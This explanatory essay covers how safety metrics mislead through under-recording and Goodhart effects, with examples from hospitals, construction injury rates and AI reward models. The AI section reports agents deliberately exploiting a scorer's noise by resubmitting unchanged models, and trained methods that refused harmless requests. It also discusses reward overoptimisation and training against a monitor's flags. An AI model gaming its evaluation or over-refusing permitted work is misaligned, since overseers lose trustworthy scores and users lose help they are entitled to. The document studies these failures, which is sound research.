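# Safety metrics that mislead when optimised or read alone

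## What a safety metric measures and where it can go wrong

A safety metric is a number that people use to judge how dangerous an activity is. Factories publish injury rates, hospitals count medication errors, railways count accidents per journey, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems report how often a model refuses harmful requests or misbehaves in a test. Safety concerns harm that may or may not happen. Organisations cannot measure it directly, so they count something related that they can observe. They then use these counts to compare sites, reward managers and approve products.

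Such a count can fall, or stay at zero for years, while the danger is unchanged. Examining each step that produces the count helps explain how.

### The basic terms

A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity used in place of the safety property people care about. For example, a parent might judge a playground's safety by the number of scraped knees.

A *failure* is any event that a safety metric is meant to count, whether or not anyone noticed it. A driver who drifts over the centre line at night has had a failure, even if the road is empty.

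*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which a failure could have happened, measured, for example, in hours, miles, patients or runs of an AI model. A car that stays in a garage all year gets no dents, but that is no evidence of how well its owner drives.

*Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that a detector, test or reviewer finds. A proofreader who catches eight of the ten misprints on a page has a sensitivity of 80%. The two that the proofreader misses are called false negatives.

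The *recorded rate* is the number of failures in the record divided by the exposure. A restaurant with three entries in its complaints book for every 1,000 meals has a recorded rate of 3 per 1,000, no matter how many other diners fell ill without complaining.

### From true failures to recorded ones

Two things have to happen between a bad meal and an entry in the complaints book. The diner has to realise that the food was at fault, and somebody has to write it down. The same holds for safety records in general, which gives an identity:

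recorded rate = true failure rate × probability that someone notices a failure × probability that a noticed failure reaches the record

The identity follows from arithmetic and assumes nothing about how people behave. If N is the number of operations, F the number of failures among them, D the number of failures that someone detects and R the number of entries in the record, then R/N = F/N × D/F × R/D, because F and D cancel. Every entry must describe a real failure and appear only once, since false alarms and duplicates would raise the recorded rate, R/N. The probability of noticing, D/F, is the sensitivity of the detector, such as a smoke alarm, an inspector or an AI model that grades another model's answers.

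Consider two imaginary sites that do the same work.

| | True failures per 1,000 operations | Share noticed | Share of noticed failures recorded | Recorded failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 10 | 90% | 90% | 8.1 |
| Site B | 30 | 40% | 50% | 6 |

Site B is three times as dangerous as Site A, but its recorded rate is about a quarter lower because its record contains only 20% of the failures that happened there, compared with 81% at Site A. A head office that saw only the last column would therefore send its inspectors to Site A. Site B will keep looking safer as long as its record contains less than 27% of its failures.

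Comparisons over time go wrong in the same way. Suppose Site B repairs its machinery, cutting failures from 30 to 20 per 1,000. In the same year it installs better detectors and a simpler reporting form, so that staff notice 80% of failures and record 75% of those. The recorded rate doubles from 6 to 12, even though failures fell by a third. If staff at Site A grow tired of paperwork and record only 60% of the failures they notice, the recorded rate there drops from 8.1 to 5.4, although the actual rate is still 10 per 1,000.

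Epidemiologists have long reasoned this way about infections, using a pyramid with all the sick people in a community at the base and the officially reported cases at the tip. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* applies the pyramid to a form of pneumonia. A case reaches the tip only if the patient seeks care, a doctor makes the right diagnosis and someone reports it. If a share x of cases passes from one level to the next, analysts multiply the count at the higher level by 1/x to estimate the count at the level below. Site B's multiplier would be 5 and Site A's about 1.2.

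Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, divide the cases missing from the data into two quantities. *Disease Burden of 32 Infectious Diseases in the Netherlands, 2007-2011* defines under-ascertainment as covering sick people who never contact a health service, and under-reporting as covering patients who do, but whose doctor misdiagnoses them or whose case nobody passes on. This division differs slightly from the one in the identity above, where a misdiagnosed case counts as an unnoticed failure.

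The multipliers differ widely even between neighbouring countries. For salmonella infections, *Estimation of the Expected Change in Domestic Human Salmonella Cases in Sweden* used 6.7 for Sweden, 10 for Denmark and 16.6 for the Netherlands. At those values, 100 recorded cases correspond to 670 sick people in Sweden and 1,660 in the Netherlands. The figures are rough, since the Danish and Dutch ones come from expert opinion and the Danish estimate ranged from 5 to 20. But if they are even roughly right, ranking the three countries by recorded cases would be misleading.

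Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found something close to the two-site problem in hospitals. She expected units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. Across eight units, she instead found higher detected error rates where staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. Her explanation was that detected error rates depend on both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness may have the larger influence where errors have serious consequences. Eight units is a small sample, and a manager who saw only the counts could not tell whether the well-regarded units made more errors or reported more of them.

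### Optimising a number and reading it alone

Nobody at Site B tried to lower the recorded rate. It was low because most failures went unrecorded, and the mistake was to read it alone, without asking how much of the danger it captured. People make a different mistake when they optimise a metric by rewarding, ranking or training on it. This changes how the number relates to the danger.

Data can mislead readers even when nobody has manipulated it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who looked for entries in patients' records that predict a future stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors, though none is a plausible cause of stroke. The outcome variable recorded who had seen a doctor, received the right tests and been given the billing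 code for a stroke, rather than who had suffered one. Insurance, time off work and bias in diagnosis all affect who gets that code, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use health care a lot.

In England in the 2000s, by contrast, the government set waiting-time targets for emergency departments, and some hospitals met them by changing what was counted. According to Thomas and Uminsky, who draw on a study by Bevan and Hood, these hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, kept patients in queues of ambulances, and parked stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but 69% of patients surveyed said they had been. Some of that gap may come from faulty memory, or from patients who counted their wait from an earlier point than the hospital did. But when a hospital kept patients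 in ambulances to meet the target, the target itself caused the hospital to start counting later than the patients did.

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) similarly separates the designer's two problems, which are finding a number closer to the real goal and stopping people from exploiting whatever gap remains. The distinction matters because the problems call for different evidence. A single thorough audit of Site B, comparing the record with what happened on the floor, would show that the record captures a fifth of the failures, and that finding would stay useful until something at the site changed. Once people optimise the number, such a finding goes out of date as they learn to exploit the gap.

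*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how a metric can become outdated, using the example of scores for the explanations that AI systems give of their own outputs. Researchers check a score against a set of existing systems and find that it tracks quality reasonably well. Developers then build new systems mainly to score higher. Even if no one cheats, the systems in use no longer resemble the ones in the original check, so nobody knows whether the score still tracks quality.

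An organisation can easily make both mistakes at once. If head office promises a bonus for a lower rate and Site A's staff respond by recording only 60% of what they notice, the bonus has changed how the rate relates to the danger. Head office then makes the second mistake when it reads the fall from 8.1 to 5.4 as progress.

### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

The best-known warnings about metrics date from the 1970s and concern optimisation. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on evaluating social programmes, wrote in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make public decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and that the indicator then distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that a police department solves. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or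 by recording them only after solving the case. Outsiders could hardly check, because no independent list of complaints existed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, came to his version through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, and each targeted the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relations had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when people use it for control. In a later encyclopedia entry, which a blog on central banking reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper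 analysis.

Later quotations of the same entry mostly leave out its point that authorities that set a target also want to show that they have met it. They may therefore not intervene when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result. A safety regulator or a head office can be in the same position, which makes its oversight of the figures less reliable than it appears.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote today, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. She took the idea from *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, where Hoskin (1996) wrote that every measure that becomes a target becomes a bad measure. Strathern's wording is easy to remember, but it is more absolute than that of Goodhart, who described only a tendency. It also leaves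 out Campbell's second claim, that the activity itself suffers along with the number. That claim is more serious for safety, because a hospital that cancels operations to meet a waiting-time target worsens its care as well as distorting the statistic.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the law into several mechanisms and note that Campbell arguably stated the idea first. None of the three famous formulations applies to Site B, because its recorded rate misled head office before anyone had made it a target.

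### Counting what does not happen

Most of what an organisation counts is something it wants, and leaving some of it out tends to cause trouble for somebody. If a shop assistant forgets to ring up a sale, for example, the till doesn't balance that evening. But when a foreman forgets to log an injury, the site's record for that month looks better, and people rarely look for errors that make a site look safer.

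Part of the reason is that success in safety means that harmful events do not occur. *HRO and RE* (Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues, 2019), which compares two schools of safety research, discusses a phrase that the organisation theorist Karl Weick introduced in 1987, describing safety, or reliability, as a "dynamic non-event". It is dynamic because people keep making small adjustments to hold problems in check, and a non-event because the result is an ordinary day with nothing to draw attention. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher of the other school, thought the phrase clever but asked how anyone could count a non-event, or even notice one. He proposed counting the things that go right, which are far more numerous. If one operation in 10,000 fails, there are 9,999 successes to learn from.

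Haavik and colleagues regard this redefinition, taken literally, as little more than a play on words, though they credit it with turning researchers towards everyday work. As a method of measurement, it also has the old problem that someone who does not notice a failure will record the operation as a success. In 1,000 operations at Site B, the record would show 994 successes, 24 of which would actually be failures.

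Hollnagel (2021), in *Safer Systems*, observes that workplaces usually measure safety by rates of near misses, injuries, illnesses and deaths, which means they measure it by its absence. In a conversation he invents, an industrialist wants fewer accidents, or none, and an academic replies that this is easy to achieve by telling people not to do anything. There would then be no accidents, because there would be no exposure. Dividing by exposure solves this problem, since a site that does no work has no rate. But it does not account for differences in the kind of work, because an hour at a desk and an hour on scaffolding both add one hour to the total.

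An empty accident log may come from careful work, very little work, detectors that miss most failures, or staff who are reluctant to record accidents. Tests of AI systems are ambiguous in the same way. *Preprocessing and Capability–Risk Coupling in an Event-Synchronized Dual-Frontend Speech Sensor System* analyses this ambiguity for machines that turn spoken commands into motion. Its danger rate is the share of commands the machine should reject but moves in response to. This rate equals the share of those commands whose content survives the microphone and transcription, multiplied by the share of the surviving commands that the machine acts on.

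A danger rate of 6% can describe a machine that registers every dangerous command and acts on 6 in 100, or one that registers only 10 in 100 and acts on 6 of those 10. More generally, if D is the observed danger rate and E is the share of dangerous commands that the machine registers, any E between D and 1 is consistent with D, provided the machine acts on a share D/E of the commands it registers. The rate alone therefore can't distinguish between these machines. The difference appears when the second machine is improved so that it registers every command. If it still acts on the same share of the commands it registers, its danger rate rises from 6% to 60%.

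## How optimising a safety score separates it from safety

Goodhart's law states that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it, but does not explain why. Some mechanisms only make the real improvement in safety smaller than the score suggests, while others can eliminate it or leave people in more danger than before. Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy lists four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

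### The four variants

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated. Suppose a company hires the contractor with the lowest injury rate out of 100 applicants. That low rate comes partly from careful work and partly from luck, and the luck will not carry over to the next job.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the relation between a measure and its goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks down outside it. Among ordinary smoke alarms, the more sensitive ones warn people earlier. But if an alarm is so sensitive that it goes off whenever someone makes toast, the residents will soon take out the battery and get no warning at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation goes far enough.

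In *causal* Goodhart, the score and the goal are correlated, but raising the score does not produce the goal. Careful companies often have long safety manuals because they have thought about many hazards, but a careless company does not become careful by doubling the length of its manual.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody exploits the metric for their own ends. Drivers who know where the speed cameras are can brake before each one and speed up afterwards. The cameras then record fewer offences, but the rest of the road is as dangerous as before.

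The variants are often hard to tell apart. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, caution that a symptom alone does not identify the variant, because identifying each one requires evidence of its own mechanism. If the contractor's injury rate rises on the new job, its earlier low rate may have been luck, or it may have hidden injuries to win the contract. The company would have to check the old injury records to find out.

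### The best of a hundred

The regressional case is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of an AI system, tests each one and keeps the version with the highest safety score. Each score M is the sum of the version's true safety G and an error ξ in the test:

M = G + ξ

Let G and ξ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the developer picked a version at random, its expected true safety would be 0.

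The variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The winner's expected score is therefore 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55.

G and ξ have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so knowing only the sum gives no reason to attribute more of it to one than to the other. The winner's expected true safety is therefore half its score, about 1.77, and the rest is, on average, luck in the test.

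Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. The real share of the gain is the variance of the true value divided by the variance of the true value plus that of the noise:

Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ))

If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, its variance is 4, and true safety accounts for one fifth of the variance in scores. The scores have a standard deviation of √5, so the winner scores about 5.6 on average, but its expected true safety is about 1.1. A developer using this noisier test would report a higher score but release a less safe system.

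A second test with fresh errors would reveal the problem, because the winner's expected score would drop from 3.55 to 1.77 in the first case and from 5.6 to 1.1 in the second. With noise of standard deviation 1, the winner's expected true safety is still half its expected score when the developer picks the best of 10,000 versions (2.72 against about 5.45). Under these assumptions, testing more versions produces a safer winner on average, but the developer's claims overstate its safety by more.

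### Errors with heavy tails

This fairly reassuring result depends on the bell curve, under which large errors are extremely rare. An error more than five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as personal wealth, extreme values are much more common. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.

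In this example, the developer's grading code has a bug. It adds a bonus of anywhere between 0 and 1,000 points to one test run in 1,000, chosen at random. Everything else is the same as in the first example.

| Versions tested | Winner's expected true safety without the bug | Winner's expected true safety with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
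| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

With 100 versions there is a 90% chance that the bug affects none of them. With 10,000 it almost certainly affects several, and the version with the largest bonus wins. Since the bonus has nothing to do with safety, that version is on average no safer than one picked at random. The developer's wider search has mainly been a search for the bug. (A bonus with an upper limit is not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but it has the same effect over this range.)

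Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. As the score required for selection rises, the expected true value falls back to its average without selection if the error is independent of the true value and has a heavy enough tail by comparison. It instead grows without bound if the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit.

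Heavy tails can also reverse the ranking among the top candidates. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a true value between 0 and 1 with an error that follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, the average true value rises, then falls back to its starting level. During this fall, less safe candidates tend to score higher than safer ones.

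This happens because a power-law error tends to overshoot a higher threshold by more. In one of the distributions they plotted, errors of at least x average five thirds of x. Suppose the pass mark is 10. A version with a true safety of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass. If it passes, its error averages 15 and its score 16. A version with a true safety of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and if it passes, its score averages 16.7. Fewer of the less safe versions pass, but those that do score higher on average.

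In all of these cases, the selected candidate is at worst no safer than one picked at random. It can be less safe than that if the errors in the score depend on how safe a candidate is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which the errors average zero and vary equally at every level of safety, but extreme errors are more common for less safe candidates. As selection for high scores gets stricter, the chosen candidates become more dangerous without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a milder example, in which a random candidate has an expected value of 1 and strict selection drives the expected value towards 0, the lowest possible value. A real test would behave like this if the most dangerous systems were also the best at fooling it.

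Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Nobody can fully specify what people want from such a system, so nobody can measure how a proxy's errors are distributed or find the breaking point in advance. A proxy also leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained, and the error can grow in any of them. They conclude that optimisation plausibly harms the goal by default.

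They acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Their claim that the harmful case is the likely one is less secure than their claim that the breaking point is unknown, because not knowing a tail's shape is no evidence that it is heavy. The available measurements are weak evidence for light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available models of the kind developers use to score a language model's answers. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one set of results was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of the true value in practice.

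### Effort moves to the task that pays

Optimising a measure can do damage even when the measure contains no error. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker bears the burden of the effort and decides how to divide it between the tasks.

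Take a maintenance crew that repairs reported faults and also looks for faults that nobody has reported. The manager can count completed repairs but not the care with which the crew looks. The crew is content to work 40 hours a week, dislikes working more or less than that, and does not mind how the hours are divided. If it spends r hours on repairs and s hours on searching, its cost is

½(r + s − 40)²

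On a flat wage the crew works 40 hours and divides them as the manager asks, say 20 and 20. Now the manager adds a bonus of b for each hour's worth of completed repairs, so the crew maximises

br − ½(r + s − 40)²

An hour of searching is as much work for the crew as an hour of repairs but earns nothing extra, so s drops to 0 and r rises to 40 + b. With a bonus of 2, the crew works 42 hours, all on repairs. The number of completed repairs more than doubles, but nobody looks for hidden faults any more. An audit of the repair log would find nothing wrong, because every repair is genuine.

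The crew shifts all its hours to repairs here because it regards the two kinds of work as interchangeable. If it preferred some variety, a small bonus would move only some of the hours. If one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task can improve both. For instance, a mechanic who opens a machine to replace a belt may notice a cracked bearing. Where the tasks compete, the best reward for the measured one in Holmström and Milgrom's model is weaker, and sometimes zero. Another solution is to give the two tasks to different people, so that the bonus for repairs cannot draw anyone away from the search.

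### A reward model pushed too far

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured what happens when developers keep optimising an imperfect proxy. They used language models of the GPT-3 generation, so the numbers are historical. They studied the *reward model*, an AI model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers train language models to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This score is a proxy for human judgement of the whole answer, including qualities other than safety.

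Collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would have been expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of human judges. They called its ratings the gold score. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of those comparisons to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models while tracking the gold score.

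They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one, much like the developer with 100 versions. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the language model itself towards answers with higher scores. In both cases, the team measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from that of the original model, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With d as its square root, the gold score R followed these curves:

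best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is 0 for the original model. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly that gain erodes. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), returns to 0 at d = α/β and is negative after that. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. The score from the small reward model kept climbing after the gold score had begun to fall.

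The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000. This is a stronger check than fitting a curve to existing results. Larger reward models degraded more slowly under optimisation, and more training data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't over-optimise noticeably more.

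Independent normal noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to extremal Goodhart. For instance, if longer answers were better in all of its training examples, a reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. They did not think adversarial effects played a part, since their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model. The experiment also left out any difference between the gold score, which itself came from a model, and what people want.

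As a safeguard, developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. In the 2022 experiment this penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early, though the team warned that the result might depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues then proved that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could give its usual answers almost all the time and, very rarely, an answer that the reward model vastly overrates. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high while it stayed very close to the original model and was no more useful. The penalty does work when the errors are independent and light-tailed, but developers seldom check whether they are.

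If a safety score comes from a monitor that flags misbehaviour, training a model against those flags can also reduce their number without removing the misbehaviour.

### Automated researchers and ten kinds of misbehaviour

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether hard optimisation of safety scores produces gains that show up elsewhere. Teams of five AI agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work. For up to 48 hours, the agents invented training methods and applied them to small open models, trying to raise the scores on three to five public benchmarks.

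Each benchmark score was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these scores. Because a geometric mean multiplies its values together, a method that made no improvement on even a single benchmark scored zero overall.

The gains largely held on evaluations that the agents had not optimised. For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, the researchers kept one benchmark that the agents had no access to, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and talks to the model over several turns. The selected methods did better than the untrained model for almost every misbehaviour and conversation length, and they also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The audits are stronger evidence than the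 hidden benchmarks, because the researchers had used those benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to audit. However, another Anthropic model was both auditor and judge, so it may miss the same problems as the agents.

Optimising only one benchmark worked much less well. A team working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it processes, closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it optimised, but its method scored −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks it had not seen. Three larger teams, each optimising a different benchmark of harmful requests, also made almost no progress on average on the others. On two of those three benchmarks, the methods with the biggest gains also tended to refuse harmless requests.

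Even with several benchmarks, the methods with the highest scores were rated little or no safer than those near the middle of the agents' ranking. For deception, the auditor rated the untrained model 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. A mid-ranked method reduced the rating to 5.4 and the top-ranked method reduced it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with the mid-ranked method and to 2.1 with the top-ranked one. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each problem, too few to show whether safety stops improving or keeps improving slowly as benchmark scores rise. A method at the bottom of the deception ranking had a slightly positive benchmark score but was rated 8.1, less safe than the untrained model.

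The winning scores were also too high because, as worked out above, each was the best of roughly 150 noisy results. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result. The cases are few, but they show agents deliberately exploiting a scorer's errors, which Gao and colleagues had thought models in 2022 could not do.

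Some of the improvement also came with a loss of ability that the safety score didn't measure. The reported methods made all ten models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the researchers' check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues call both the benchmarks and the audits proxies for misbehaviour in production, and they did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training. They also chose problems that people already know how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about research questions that have no such measure. Automated researchers working on those questions could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and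 a developer would then wrongly believe that its next system was safe. The success of the August study does not answer that concern, because its agents always had a benchmark against which to correct their work.

### When optimising a proxy helps

A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target, although Strathern's sentence, taken literally, implies otherwise. The best of 100 versions is safer than a random one, the gold score rose before it fell, and the 2026 agents made models behave better in conversations they had not trained for. A proxy can even become more reliable as it is optimised harder. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that if both the true value and the error follow power laws, and the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates approaches 1. If a few designs are hundreds of times safer than the rest, even a rather noisy test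 will find them.

Whether optimisation helps depends first on the errors. They should have lighter tails than the true value, and they should not run strongly against it. For normal distributions, a formula from Majka and El-Mhamdi gives the expected change in the true value for each extra point of score. If a is the variance of the true value, b that of the error and c their covariance, the change is

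(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

In the first example a and b were 1 and c was 0, which gives one half. If a is still 1 but b is 4 and c is −1.5, so that less safe candidates tend to get more favourable errors, the result is −¼, and a higher score predicts lower safety. This cannot happen if the true value varies more than the error.

Whether selecting for a high score improves safety depends on how the score's errors are distributed, as well as on its correlation with safety. In the best-of-100 example, picking the top 1% worked well with a correlation of 0.71 because the errors were normally distributed. When errors have thicker tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that even with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half of candidates may be counterproductive, and that safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulated 100,000 content recommendation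 algorithms, using a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was but had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The algorithm that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available scored 56,539. They present this as a suggestive toy example, not as proof that real recommendation systems behave this way.

Optimising a safety score makes an activity safer if the easiest way to raise the score is to remove hazards. Requiring progress on several different measures at once makes shortcuts harder to find than they were for the single-benchmark teams in 2026. Somebody still has to do the work that earns no reward, such as the maintenance crew's search for hidden faults.

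Finally, people have to stop optimising in time. Nobody can calculate the breaking point beforehand, as Maier and colleagues say, but people can sometimes notice it while optimising. Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked because they measured it throughout and never optimised it. An organisation can do something similar by keeping one good measure of safety out of its targets and stopping when that measure no longer improves. This works only while nobody uses the reserved measure to choose between systems. A developer who retrains a system until it passes the final audit is again picking the best of many noisy results, so the audit score will be too high for the same reason as the first score.

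## Failures that are noticed but never recorded

A nurse gives a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller and realises it an hour later. For the mistake to appear in national statistics, she has to report it, a manager has to agree that it is the kind of event the hospital counts, and the hospital has to pass it on. The identity between true and recorded failures treated these steps as a single quantity, the probability that a noticed failure reaches the record. For a published figure, that quantity is itself a product:

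share published = share of noticed failures that staff report × share of those reports that the organisation counts × share of counted failures that it publishes

If each share is 80%, the published figure contains 51% of the noticed failures. If each is 50%, it contains 12.5%.

Different people control these steps, and they have different reasons to leave a failure out. The nurse may fear blame or lack the time to fill in a form. The manager's bonus or inspection may depend on the monthly total. The executives who decide what to publish have to think about lawsuits, customers and regulators. These pressures all lower the figure, so the omissions add up. They are also hard to audit, because someone who checks whether the hospital classified its reports correctly sees only the failures that were reported.

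### Injury rates, bonuses and contracts

Employers in the United States summarise workplace injuries in the *total recordable incident rate* (TRIR):

TRIR = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

A TRIR of 1.2 means 1.2 recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time workers (40 hours a week for 50 weeks each). The US regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, broadly treats a work injury as recordable if it causes death, unconsciousness, days off, restricted duties or a job transfer, or needs medical treatment beyond first aid. Stitching a cut counts as medical treatment, while closing it with adhesive strips counts as first aid. The rate therefore depends partly on how a clinic treats an injury, which an employer can try to influence.

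A construction company with 500 full-time workers, who work a million hours a year, has a TRIR of 1.2 if it records six injuries. If a client accepts bids only from contractors at 1.0 or below, the company is allowed five. If a supervisor persuades the clinic to close one of the cuts with strips instead of stitches, that injury isn't recordable and the company can bid. At a company with 100 workers, each recordable injury adds a full point to the TRIR, so a single cut can decide whether it gets the work, and chance already has a large effect on such small numbers.

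A bonus has a similar effect. In purely financial terms, hiding an injury pays if the bonus is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. With a $10,000 bonus and a $50,000 penalty, it pays whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Hidden injuries are hard to discover because most workplaces, like Campbell's police departments, have no independent list to compare with the official record.

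For the *CSRA Annual Safety in Practice Report*, Oguz Erkal, Bowley and colleagues (2025) surveyed 72 member companies of the Construction Safety Research Alliance at the University of Colorado. All but three tracked a company-wide injury rate, and 24 tied pay to safety figures, with 21 of them using the TRIR. The bonuses went mainly to executives and managers, and only four companies offered them to the whole workforce. So in most of these companies, the people with a bonus at stake oversaw how injuries were handled and were seldom the ones who got hurt.

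Companies that paid such bonuses said the pressure still reached workers. Leaders overreacted to minor injuries, which one respondent described as "sending in the cavalry when medical treatment occurs". Workers became reluctant to report injuries and near misses, and some managers focused on keeping injuries off the log, including by downgrading them. These are the companies' own impressions, and the survey did not count how many injuries were left out or downgraded.

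When the whole workforce shares a bonus, colleagues add to the pressure not to report injuries, even without a manager telling anyone to keep quiet. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 receives $500 if the quarter passes without a recordable injury. A worker who reports a sprained wrist loses $500 and costs the other 19 people $9,500 between them.

Abolishing bonuses for low injury rates does not remove the pressure to keep the rates low if clients still ask for them. Some of the 45 companies that tracked injury rates without tying bonuses to them used the figures in bids and to qualify as contractors. Three companies had decided against a newer method, in which observers check whether crews have controlled the most dangerous hazards. Their reasons included pressure from clients to keep using the traditional rates.

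Bonuses can also prevent injuries. Companies told Oguz Erkal and colleagues that bonuses for a low rate kept safety visible and brought it funding, and some had hired athletic trainers to reduce strains. A few thought that a shared financial stake encouraged people to report. A falling TRIR could therefore reflect prevented injuries, unreported injuries or both, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

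One way to estimate how many injuries go unrecorded is to see what happens to the recorded rate when companies care less about it. Oguz Erkal and colleagues compared 13 companies that had concluded the TRIR was invalid and turned to other measures with 16 that had not, using data from 2.43 billion working hours between 2018 and 2024. Injury rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the change. Afterwards, the TRIR in the 13 companies rose by an average of 0.35 from a starting level of 1.16, or about 30%, and the effect grew over time.

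They interpret the rise as fuller reporting. If they are right and the true injury rate stayed the same, the earlier records contained at most 77% (1.16/1.51) of the recordable injuries. The share would be lower if workers continued to hide some injuries.

But companies that stop watching minor injuries might also stop preventing them. The same report includes an analysis of the Energy Wheel, a chart that helps crews look for hazards by type of energy, such as gravity or electricity. In 14 companies that adopted it, the TRIR fell by 0.43 from 1.00, and Oguz Erkal and colleagues take this as a real fall in injuries. The alliance promotes both changes, and its report treats a rise in the TRIR after one as more honest reporting and a fall after the other as better safety. Both interpretations may be correct, but the TRIR alone cannot confirm either, and the report makes no causal claims. Deaths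 would be a useful check, because they are hard to hide and should not increase if only the reporting has changed.

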